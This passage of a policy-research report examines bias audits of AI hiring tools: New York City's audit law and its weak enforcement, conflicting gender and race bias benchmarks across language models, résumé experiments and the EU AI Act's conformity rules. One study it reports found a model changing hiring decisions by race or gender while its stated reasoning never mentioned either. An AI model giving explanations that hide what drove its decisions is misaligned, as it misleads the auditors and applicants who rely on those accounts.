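The researchers also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown people belong to each group in the same proportions as the known ones. The share of ratios that could be below 0.8 then fell to 28 percent. In the city's example, about 38 of the 250 would be Black, and the ratio would lie between 0.77 and 0.94. The lower limit is still a worst case, because it assumes that the tool rejected all 38. If they had advanced at the same rate as other Black applicants, the ratio would remain 0.84.

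The milder assumption is also hard to defend, because applicants choose whether to answer the question about race, and some groups may decline more often than others. After reviewing research on how employers collect such data, Gerchick and colleagues concluded that applicants whose race was known and those whose race was unknown were unlikely to have the same makeup.

A better way to narrow the limits is to use the number of unknown applicants who advanced, which the auditor should already have. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting this number. Suppose 119 of the 250 advanced, the same rate as for the known applicants. Then at most 131 of them could be Black applicants whom the tool rejected, and at most 119 could be Black applicants who advanced. The table compares the results, again with the white selection rate held fixed.

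| What the auditor knows or assumes about the 250 people | Lowest ratio for Black applicants | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.51 | 1.27 |
| 119 of them advanced | 0.63 | 1.10 |
| 38 of them are Black | 0.77 | 0.94 |

Readers could calculate the limits in the second row without assuming anyone's race if the published summary included one more number. Those limits still include both a severe disparity and none, so the audit would remain inconclusive. An employer could narrow them further by persuading more applicants to report their race.

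### Employers that published nothing

A better audit procedure could correct many of these measurement failures, but it would not help with employers that never publish an audit. In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for the audits and notices of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans toward professional jobs. With the help of a follow-up survey, the team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants about a tool. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report.

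The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may use no automated tool, and some may give a tool's output too little weight for the law to apply. Others may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. Some may have an audit that the students failed to find, and others may have decided to keep a bad one private. Only some of these are violations, and an outsider cannot tell which explanation is correct, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Nobody outside the companies knows how many employers the law covers, so nobody can calculate what share of them comply.

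The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the others said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) likewise reported that some employers had abandoned such tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. The law may therefore have changed hiring in ways that audits cannot show, although an employer that drops a tool does not necessarily hire more fairly.

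The penalties give employers little reason to publish a bad result. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published ratio could help the plaintiffs. A company that expects a poor result may decide the fine is the smaller risk, especially if it doubts the city will impose one.

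The definition of a covered tool makes this choice easier because it depends on how much weight the employer gives the score, which applicants cannot observe. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes a Connecticut law, effective October 2027, that covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in a decision. This wording would cover more tools than New York's, but outsiders would still depend on the employer's account of how it makes decisions. The Connecticut law also requires only notices, not bias audits.

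Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers register an audit with the city before they use a tool. A register would make audits easier to find and harder to replace unnoticed, but it would not reveal employers that had decided the law did not apply to them. To identify them, the city would have to require employers to list the hiring software they use and explain why they consider any of it exempt.

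### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its then commissioner, Mayuga (2025), told the City Council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination, and that the city had given it no new resources when the law passed. She described an "education-first approach" and said the department had not received a significant number of complaints.

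In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 through June 2025. The Comptroller found the enforcement ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and identified at least 17 potential cases.

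Two sets of reviewers reached very different results from the same documents, so some of this disagreement is itself a reliability problem. The department had a written procedure, the "Enforcement Workbook", that could have made its reviews more consistent, but did not use it. It also did not consult the city's technology office when deciding whether a company had broken the law. The 17 issues are still only potential violations, and the correct number could be lower.

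In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt report that the Comptroller's staff found issues with the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts these audits and has an interest in stricter enforcement. They add that the 32 companies came from lists published by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, the civil rights organization where Gerchick and one of the coauthors work. Because the department had examined only companies already known to have posted an audit, its review could not detect missing audits.

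The complaint system could not make up for this. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public hotline, and DLA Piper reports that 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even with a working hotline, few applicants would know that a tool had screened them, or that it counted enough in the decision for the law to apply. So the small number of complaints Mayuga mentioned is poor evidence that employers were complying.

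The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more help from the technology office and closer review of bias audits. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. The first two refusals matter most for coverage, because a department that waits for complaints will rarely discover an employer that has published nothing.

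Wright and colleagues interpret the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the department has this power but had rarely used it. If the Comptroller is right, the city could look for missing audits without changing the law.

In 2026, the department got a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new division for research and data analysis. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has made algorithmic decisions one of his priorities. Yet in August, Cunningham and Witt still described enforcement of the hiring law as quiet, and neither they nor DLA Piper mention a fine under it.

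More active enforcement would probably produce more audits with fewer obvious errors. It would not make the ratios more informative, because an employer can follow the rule exactly and still publish a ratio of 0.84 that is consistent with anything from a severe disparity to none.

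## Ten bias tests run on the same ten language models

New York's audits are missing data because real applicants can decline to state their race or sex. A tester who invents the applicants knows both, and can give a language model cases that differ only in race or sex. But testers can invent cases and score the answers in many ways. Guey and colleagues ran ten bias tests, some already published and some newly built, on the same ten models. Most of the tests showed gender bias, but they gave different results about which models were the most biased and whether the bias favored men or women.

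### The ten tests

All ten tests concern gender and occupation. Together they contain 268 questions about 40 occupations, with 12 to 40 questions per test. The models came from the United States (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick), China (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, MiMo V2.5 and Kimi K2) and Europe (Mistral Large). Guey and colleagues sent every question to every model three times through the same online service, so that differences in access could not affect the comparison.

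The researchers converted each test's results to a common score, which is positive if the model favors men or follows the usual stereotype and negative if it favors women. On the Hiring test, for example, the average of −0.37 corresponds to choosing the woman in a little over two-thirds of cases. In the table, "size" is the average distance from zero, and "direction" is the ordinary average, in which opposite leanings cancel out.

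| Test | What the model does | Size | Direction | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes an imagined person | 0.57 | +0.57 | 0.39 |
| Hiring | Chooses between two equal candidates | 0.39 | −0.37 | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | 0.38 | −0.38 | 0.11 |
| WinoBias | Decides whom a pronoun refers to | 0.27 | +0.27 | 0.57 |
| OpinionQA | Answers an opinion survey about work | 0.19 | +0.19 | 0.04 |
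| Reference Letters | Writes a letter of recommendation | 0.14 | −0.04 | None |
| BOLD | Writes freely about a prompt | 0.06 | −0.04 | None |
| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions about named people | 0.04 | 0.00 | None |
| BiasAsker | Compares two groups | Near 0 | – | 0.39, due to one model |
| BBQ | Answers questions that the text leaves open | Near 0 | – | None |

BBQ and BiasAsker detected almost no bias because the models nearly always gave a neutral answer such as "unknown" or "equal". Both tests are widely cited, and Guey and colleagues suggest that developers have trained this kind of bias out of their leading models. A vendor could therefore report an excellent BBQ score for a model that favors one sex on five of the other tests.

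### Which tests found bias

Guey and colleagues report that the other eight tests all detected bias, with 95 percent confidence intervals that exclude zero. This standard is too easy to meet because the intervals are for the average size of the measured bias, which cannot be negative and exceeds zero unless every model scores exactly zero. If ten models answered the 12 questions of the Hiring test by coin toss, the average size would be about 0.23, and the interval would exclude zero.

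The direction of the scores provides a stricter check. If a test has detected a real leaning among these models, the average score should keep its sign when the researchers draw a new sample from the questions. It did so in 95 to 100 percent of samples for Marked Personas, Hiring, BiasLab, WinoBias and OpinionQA. BOLD reached 90 percent, but its effect is tiny. For Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval the figure was about half, as expected if there were no leaning. Opposite biases in different models could also produce this result by cancelling out, but differences between models explained almost none of the variation in these two tests. The evidence of bias is therefore firm for the first five tests, which all showed a substantial effect.

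### Agreement on which model is most biased

A buyer looking for the least biased model would often reach opposite conclusions from different tests. Mistral Large had the largest bias of any model on Marked Personas, BiasLab, Reference Letters and WinoBias, but no net bias on the Hiring test. GPT-5.2 had the smallest bias on Marked Personas and the third largest on Hiring.

Kendall's W measures agreement among several rankings. Each test ranks the models from least to most biased, and a model's total is the sum of its ranks across the tests. If every test gives the same order, one model always ranks first and another always ranks last, so the totals are far apart. If the orders are unrelated, each model's high and low ranks mostly cancel, and the totals are close together. W is the spread of the totals divided by the largest possible spread, so it runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical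 rankings.

The eight tests other than BBQ and BiasAsker gave a W of 0.07. Guey and colleagues shuffled the rankings 20,000 times to see how much agreement chance would produce. The shuffled rankings had an average W of 0.12, and 83 percent of the shuffles gave a W at least as high as the real one (p = 0.83). Significant agreement would have required a W above 0.23. With so few models and tests, the result rules out strong agreement but not weak agreement.

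### Noise or different constructs

The tests might disagree because they measure different things or because each measures the same thing badly. Guey and colleagues checked each test's reliability by splitting its questions in half and comparing the models' scores on the two halves. WinoBias and Hiring were the most reliable, at 0.57 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Several tests had no reliable signal, and tests this noisy could not agree closely even if they all measured the same thing.

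Low reliability may only mean that the ten models are too alike to tell apart. To check this, Guey and colleagues added a positive control, a case where a working test should succeed. They ran most of the tests on six older or smaller models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B, which they expected to differ more. The reliability of Marked Personas rose from 0.39 to 0.71, of BiasLab from 0.11 to 0.22, and of OpinionQA from 0.04 to 0.13. But agreement between the tests remained no better than chance, with a W of 0.13 for all sixteen models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones alone. Only two of the six tests in this comparison gave the weaker group worse bias scores. Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests most likely measure different constructs, because removing some of the noise did not make them agree.

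The control supports that conclusion only weakly, because a lot of noise remained. If two tests measure the same property with independent errors, their expected correlation is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For Marked Personas and BiasLab on the larger set of models, that is √(0.71 × 0.22), or about 0.40. For BiasLab and OpinionQA it is 0.17. Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval had no reliable signal on either set of models. The six tests could therefore have shown little agreement even if they all measured the same property. WinoBias and Hiring would have been the most informative tests to include, but the researchers did not run them on the weaker models.

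The original scores for WinoBias and Hiring are better evidence. Among the nine models scored on both tests, those with more bias on one tended to have less on the other, with a rank correlation of about −0.6. With only nine models, chance would produce a correlation this strong nearly one time in ten. But noise alone would pull the correlation toward zero, not make it negative, so the two tests probably measure different things.

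### Direction depends on the format of the answer

WinoBias and Hiring showed bias in opposite directions. Models usually favored women when they had to choose a candidate or take a position on paired statements, but usually followed the male stereotype when they described a person or interpreted a pronoun. The opinion survey is a partial exception, because it required a choice on a scale and the answers still leaned toward the stereotype.

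This explains some of the disagreement about rankings. The models that most often read a pronoun as male were generally the ones that did not favor women in hiring. If the tests rank models from most female-favoring to most male-favoring, W rises to 0.21, just short of significance (p = 0.09). But a buyer who wants the least biased model usually counts a leaning in either direction as bias, and when models are ranked by the size of their leaning, the agreement disappears. A rule that ranks models by bias must therefore specify whether favoring women counts the same as favoring men.

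Guey and colleagues repeated eight of the tests with questions about social class and age. On class, the test format made an even larger difference. When the models had to choose between an elite candidate and a working-class one, they picked the working-class candidate in 273 of 278 decisions. In free descriptions of people, they still leaned mildly toward the stereotype. Some of the 278 decisions are repeated answers to the same few questions, so they are weaker evidence than 278 independent ones, but the result is too one-sided to be chance. The tests' rankings of the models again showed no significant agreement (W = 0.10, p = 0.82).

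On age, however, the Hiring test favored younger candidates while BiasLab favored older people, although both tests require a choice. The ten tests ranked the models more similarly than chance would predict (W = 0.32, p = 0.012). But only seven models had a score on every test, and the agreement was no longer statistically significant when Guey and colleagues removed the tests that barely distinguished between models.

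### Refusals as a separate result

Some models refused to choose. Claude Sonnet 4 declined every question on the gender version of the Hiring test, explaining that it could not decide from names alone. On the age version, neither Claude nor GPT-5.2 gave any usable choices. Claude refused only 8 percent of the questions about class.

Scoring a refusal as zero bias would reward a model for not answering and treat a developer's policy as a measurement of fairness. But leaving refusals out meant that Guey and colleagues had to drop Claude from their gender ranking for what may have been the right response. They recommend reporting "declined" as a third outcome alongside the bias score.

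Refusals also affect applicants, who may wait for a human reviewer or drop out of the process if a screening tool refuses to assess them. An audit would need to report the refusal rate for each group, because a tool that refused to assess women more often than men could harm women even if it treated everyone it assessed equally.

### How many questions a ranking needs

More questions make a test more reliable, and the Spearman-Brown formula estimates how many it needs. Let *T* be the variance in scores that comes from real differences between models, and *E* the variance that comes from the particular choice of questions. Reliability is the share of the total that is real:

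r = T / (T + E)

Making the test *k* times as long leaves *T* unchanged but divides *E* by *k*, because errors on individual questions average out. The new reliability is therefore

r* = T / (T + E/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Solving for *k* gives the required increase in length:

k = r*(1 − r) / (r(1 − r*))

In this last formula, *r** is a single symbol for the target reliability. Guey and colleagues set it at 0.8, so scores from two different question sets of the same length should correlate at about 0.8.

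| Test | Current questions | Reliability | Increase needed | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 12 | 0.557 | 3.2 times | About 38 |
| Marked Personas | 40 | 0.392 | 6.2 times | About 248 |
| BiasLab | 32 | 0.113 | 31.4 times | About 1,000 |

These numbers are rough. The 95 percent interval for the Hiring test's reliability runs from −0.54 to 0.97, so the test may already be long enough or may have no reliable signal. In one of the test's largest gaps, Qwen3-235B chose the woman on 11 of 12 questions (a score of −0.83) and Mistral Large chose her on 6 (a score of 0.00). Two identical models would differ by that much about 7 percent of the time, and the study compares many pairs of models, so the gap is weak evidence that these two differ.

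The number of questions required also depends on which models the buyer is comparing. With the reliability of 0.71 that Marked Personas reached across all sixteen models, the formula gives about 65 questions instead of 248. A law therefore cannot sensibly set one number of questions for every comparison, but it could set a required reliability and make the auditor show that the test reaches it on the models being compared. Even then, a longer test would only make its own ranking more repeatable, and a Hiring test with 38 questions could still produce a ranking that contradicts the one from WinoBias.

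### Limits of the comparison

Guey and colleagues rebuilt all ten tests from their published descriptions and did not check the results against the original software. Their versions of Reference Letters and BOLD used word lists in place of the original scoring methods, so the poor reliability of those two tests may not apply to the originals. BiasLab is the researchers' own test, but the tests still disagree when it is excluded. They also created the Hiring test for this study, and much of the evidence that forced choices favor women depends on it. All the questions were in English, and none concerned race.

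### Résumé experiments that favor different groups

Résumé experiments are closer to what hiring laws regulate. Researchers give a model applications with the same qualifications but different signs of race or sex. Economists first used this method on human employers. The results of these studies also conflict on which groups the models favor.

The most recent study, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), found an advantage for men. It used twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for the male versions.

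Besides changing names and pronouns in those versions, the researchers described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". They repeated the test on 300 résumés with identical descriptions for men and women. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap. The rest came from the descriptions, so the full gap overstates the effect of gender alone.

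Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) found in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* that most models favor women. They had models answer "yes" or "no" to whether an applicant should get a phone screen, and compared 24,024 pairs of applicants by race and twice as many by gender. The yes rate for GPT-3.5, released in 2023, was 2.12 percentage points higher for White-sounding names than for Black-sounding names, and 1.92 points higher for men than for women. None of the thirteen newer models significantly favored White names, and nine favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Ten of the twelve newer models in the gender comparison favored women, by up to 5.80 points. Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, but GPT-3.5 is the only older model in their study.

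The two studies measured different decisions, so both could be right. A model can be more likely to invite a woman to an interview and still estimate a lower salary for her. DeepSeek's models may be an example. Gao and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model favored women by 2.12 points, and Keita and colleagues found that one estimated higher salaries for men, though the two studies may have tested different versions.

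Language models can treat résumés differently by ethnicity and gender even when the names are removed. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, created 4,100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore that listed languages, volunteering and hobbies typical of different groups. Across 18 models, résumés with signs of Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best, and those with signs of Malay and Indian women did worst. Some of the hobbies, such as membership of a robotics club, could be relevant to a job. But when only the listed language differed, the version associated with Chinese applicants still won most often in all four models checked.

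The format changed the gender result here too. When models scored each résumé separately, men ranked above women in all four ethnic groups. When models compared each résumé with a neutral one, men ranked above women among Chinese and Caucasian applicants but below them among Malay and Indian applicants.

Realistic detail in a prompt can also create a gap. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), models told not to discriminate showed little bias on a simple prompt. Adding information from Meta's careers page produced gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in favor of Black applicants in GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Across all experiments, gaps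 reached 12 points and consistently favored Black and female applicants.

An auditor who read the models' explanations would have missed this bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the applicant's race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either. These results also help explain why Vohra and Ravikiran, who used short prompts without company details, found no significant disparities. An auditor who uses a bare prompt may learn little about a product that adds an employer's instructions.

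### A screener that treats everyone alike because it cannot judge them

In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested 13 versions of eight AI services on three résumés, changing only the names. The fast version of xAI's Grok gave every racial and gender group the same average score on two of the three résumés, which looks perfectly fair.

Webster then gave the models résumés that did not fit the job. For a human resources manager position, Grok gave 92 points out of 100 to both an experienced human resources manager and a bank's call-center manager, and 89 to a finance manager. The fast version of ChatGPT gave the same three résumés 83, 61 and 24. Grok treated the groups alike on those two résumés because it gave almost everyone a high score.

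Webster used only three résumés and the free versions available in 2025, so the scores do not describe current products. They do show that a bias score should be paired with a test of competence. Without one, a tool like this could earn an impact ratio close to 1 in New York's audit.

### Faults in the audit software

Li and colleagues found several faults in their own programs while running five safety tests on two small models. Their script could not read most of one model's answers to a truthfulness test. Another test presents two sentences and measures whether the model prefers the more stereotypical one. The program had marked the stereotypical sentence as correct, so a Mistral model scored 0.99. That score meant the model had preferred the stereotype almost every time, although it looked like excellent fairness.

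Another program always listed the correct answers first, which rewarded any model that tended to pick the first option, and one model got a perfect score in an early run. A third was meant to test whether changing the answer labels affected the results, but it never passed the new labels to the model, so an auditor would have concluded that the model was perfectly stable. Li and colleagues introduced another error while fixing this one. The new program searched the model's 50 most probable next words for the two words it needed, and when it found neither, it recorded the more common answer.

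None of these faults caused a crash or an obviously wrong number. Li and colleagues found the last one only by inspecting the probabilities behind the scores. They propose six checks and a public log of every fault, including how it changed the results and whether the auditor fixed it. None of their ten combinations of model and test could pass all six checks, because some checks were not yet fully implemented. Their study covers one set of programs, so it cannot show how common such faults are. Still, a law could require the log and require auditors to keep the raw answers so that others can recalculate the scores. Guey and colleagues published the raw answers from their study.

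### The claims that one audit can support

A single audit can support the claim that a model is biased on a particular task if the effect keeps its direction when the questions change. Showing that a model has no bias is harder. Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to their data to test whether their method could detect them. It recovered an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but its estimates for disparities of 0.05 and 0.10 did not differ significantly from zero. An audit that reports no bias should state the smallest disparity it could have detected, as theirs did.

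A claim about which group a model favors is valid only for the test format the auditor used. If an employer's software scores applicants one at a time, the audit should do the same, with the employer's real instructions and job descriptions. A test that forces the model to choose between two candidates could identify the wrong group as favored.

To rank vendors, the buyer has to choose a task, decide whether bias toward either group counts equally, and give every model the same questions, with enough of them to distinguish the models. The result would justify saying that one model showed less bias than another on that task, but not that it is less biased in general. The published evidence does not support a contract that awards points for the best score on a single general bias test.

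## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that develops a hiring tool must establish that the tool meets the Act's requirements before selling it, but the company chooses most of the measurements it uses to do so. New York City, by contrast, prescribes a formula for auditing hiring tools but sets no limit that a tool must meet.

The Act entered into force in August 2024 and is taking effect in stages. Its most extensive duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for recruitment, education and credit assessment, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). The Act calls the developer of such a system the provider, and an employer that uses it the deployer. The provider must complete a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale. This is a procedure for showing that a product meets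 legal requirements, and the EU has long used it for goods such as toys and machinery. The duties for hiring tools begin on December 2, 2027.

### Self-assessment by the provider

Most providers of high-risk systems will assess their own products. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses under eight headings, and employment is the fourth. For headings two to eight, Article 43 of the European Commission's text requires "internal control", an assessment without a notified body (an outside organization that a government has designated to check products).

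In the version of the procedure that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider first verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements. It then examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies, and checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. Finally, it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

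Unlike New York, the EU does not require an independent auditor or a published result for a hiring tool. But the EU's technical documentation must contain far more than New York's tables of ratios, and national market surveillance authorities can demand to see it.

### Metrics and thresholds defined in advance

Under Article 9 of the Commission's text, the provider must test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's intended purpose. A metric is the quantity measured, such as the share of suitable applicants a tool rejects, and a threshold is the value the system must meet. The Act leaves the choice of both to the provider and does not define "probabilistic".

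In an invented example, a provider tests a résumé screener on the records of 2,000 past applicants and finds that it would recommend 450 of 1,000 men and 345 of 1,000 women for interviews. The impact ratio is 0.77, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.69 to 0.86. The provider has set a threshold of 0.8. The screener fails if the measured ratio must reach the threshold, but it passes if failure requires the whole interval to be below the threshold. Testing laboratories use a written decision rule to settle this, but Article 9 does not require a rule for handling uncertainty. It also does not prevent the provider from choosing a threshold of 0.75, as long as the provider can defend that value as appropriate.

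The words "prior defined" offer some protection, because a provider that follows them cannot run the test first and then pick the metric that looks best. However, the provider does not have to submit its choice to anyone beforehand, so an inspector checking whether the threshold was set before the result was known has to rely on the provider's own dated records.

Article 9 also requires that the risk remaining after all precautions be "judged to be acceptable". The text does not specify who decides this. Under internal control, the provider decides, and its decision stands unless an authority disagrees.

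### Examining the data for bias

*Article 10* of the Commission's text, the Act's main provision on bias, requires providers to examine the data used to train, validate and test a system for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. Providers must also take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as complete and free of errors as possible. The article sets no minimum sample size, no test of representativeness and no limit on how differently the finished system may treat two groups.

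Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. For the invented screener, the result depends on the assumption that recruiters' labels measure suitability. In the past applicants' records, these labels mark 500 of the men and 350 of the women as suitable. Judged by these labels, the screener treats men and women alike, rejecting 20 percent of the suitable applicants of each sex and advancing 10 percent of the unsuitable ones.

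Suppose a panel reviews the records and decides that the recruiters wrongly marked down 150 women for career breaks. The screener had advanced only 15 of those women. The system and its decisions have not changed, but under the corrected labels it rejects 205 of 500 suitable women, or 41 percent, compared with 20 percent of suitable men. Article 10 should lead a careful provider to question the labels, but it does not require a panel review. A provider with no reason to doubt its recruiters could therefore report equal error rates in good faith.

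### Sensitive data for bias testing

A provider can usually test for gender bias with the data it already has, but testing for ethnic bias is harder. EU data protection law treats ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age, as special categories of data, which organizations may process only on limited grounds.

The original Article 10 allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data when they needed the data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI replaced this permission with a wider one in a new Article 4a. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) explain that deployers can also introduce bias and that bias can arise in systems outside the high-risk category. The new permission therefore also covers deployers of high-risk systems,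 as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. For example, an employer can use it to check how a screening tool it bought treats its own applicants.

The conditions remain strict. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that the processing must be strictly necessary and that anonymized or synthetic data must be inadequate for the purpose. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists pseudonymization, access controls, limits on sharing and timely deletion, and notes that the amendment creates no duty to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have that duty under Article 10, and the amendment only permits others to process the data.

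*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), reports that the technology industry group CCIA Europe welcomed the wider permission. The consumer organization BEUC objected to allowing sensitive data for all AI systems, and Europe's data protection authorities called for strict limits.

The safeguards also limit what an audit can measure. Synthetic applicants can show whether a screener reacts to a foreign-sounding name, but not how many real applicants from each ethnic group it rejects. Deleting personal data on time protects applicants but can prevent an inspector from repeating the provider's calculation a year later. A provider could reduce this problem by keeping its code and the counts for each group, though an inspector would still have to trust the counts.

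### Accuracy declared to the employer

Article 15 of the Commission's text requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". The provider must declare the level and the metric in the instructions for use, so the employer will see both even if it never sees the rest of the file.

A single tool can have several correct accuracy figures. On the test data, the screener's decisions match the recruiters' labels for 86 percent of applicants. If an employer uses it for a job with 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 are suitable, and the error rates stay the same, the screener advances 80 suitable applicants and 90 unsuitable ones. Its accuracy rises to 89 percent, but only 80 of the 170 applicants it advances (47 percent) are suitable. A tool that rejected everyone would be 90 percent accurate. Article 15 lets the provider declare the 89 percent figure, although an employer would learn more from the 47 percent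 figure.

The article does not require a margin of error for the declared level either. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with metrology (measurement) authorities. The Act's *Recital 74*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, mentions EU law on legal metrology, which sets maximum permissible errors for instruments such as shop scales. The AI Act sets no comparable limits for bias or accuracy tests.

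### One screener, two honest files

All of this evidence goes into the technical documentation. *Annex IV* of the Commission's text lists the required contents. The file must describe the test data, the metrics for accuracy and for "potentially discriminatory impacts", and the system's accuracy for particular groups. It must also explain why the performance metrics are appropriate and include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed.

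The table shows four results that providers could take from the screener's decisions on the same 2,000 applicants.

| Measure | Men | Women | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants advanced | 45% | 34.5% | Impact ratio of 0.77 |
| Suitable applicants rejected, recruiters' labels | 20% | 20% | No gap |
| Suitable applicants rejected, corrected labels | 20% | 41% | Gap of 21 points |
| Correct decisions, recruiters' labels | 85% | 86.5% | Slightly more accurate for women |

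One provider might reason that the screener's purpose is to find applicants whom recruiters would consider suitable. It would compare error rates, find no gap and declare that the system conforms. Another might reason that discrimination law concerns practices that exclude one group more than another. It would compare selection rates, set a threshold of 0.8 and find that the system fails. Both could reasonably justify their choice of metric in writing.

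Both metrics have a place in the technical literature. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), a technical report on bias from the European standards organizations, lists demographic parity, which means equal selection rates, alongside equalized odds, which means equal error rates. A tool usually cannot satisfy both. Let *p* be the share of a group that is suitable, *t* the share of suitable people whom the tool advances, and *f* the share of unsuitable people whom it advances. The group's selection rate is

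selection rate = p × t + (1 − p) × f = f + p × (t − f)

For the screener, *t* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.1 for both sexes. With *p* at 0.5 for men and 0.35 for women, the formula gives selection rates of 0.45 and 0.345. If two groups have the same error rates but different shares of suitable people, their selection rates can match only when *t* equals *f*, which means that the tool cannot distinguish suitable applicants from unsuitable ones. A provider of a useful tool therefore has to decide which kind of equality to give up, or how much of each, however much test data it has.

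The finding of no gap is also uncertain, because the 95 percent interval for the difference between the two 20 percent rates runs from about −5.5 to +5.5 percentage points. If the provider had set a limit of 5 points and required the whole interval to fall within it, the result would have been inconclusive.

The two files could differ further if the providers used different applicants, or if one only swapped names on résumés. Studies that run several bias tests on the same models, such as the one by Guey and colleagues, show how far the results can diverge. An authority that reads both files could see these choices. Because the file must include all test reports, a provider that ran both comparisons should not submit only the better one, but the file will not contain the impact ratio if the provider never calculated it.

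### Harmonized standards

The Act's drafters expected technical standards to supply much of the missing detail. A harmonized standard is a European standard that a recognized standards organization writes at the European Commission's request. Two of these organizations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee for AI called JTC 21. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that it reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities must presume it complies with the legal requirements the standard covers.

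Providers do not have to follow the harmonised standards. Those that do not must describe their own solution in their technical documentation and show that it meets the Act's requirements without a presumption of conformity, so most will probably follow the standards.

The Commission reviews draft standards against a checklist it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in a way that can be objectively verified. A bias standard that fully met these criteria would remove much of the difference between the two files. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, one of its main concerns was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

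The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to the summary in *AI Risk Management* from DIN, the German standards institute. If the final version keeps this approach and the Commission approves it, a provider could gain the presumption of conformity with a threshold it set itself. Under the standard, an inspector could still reject criteria that were vague or that the provider had not applied.

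### The draft standard on bias

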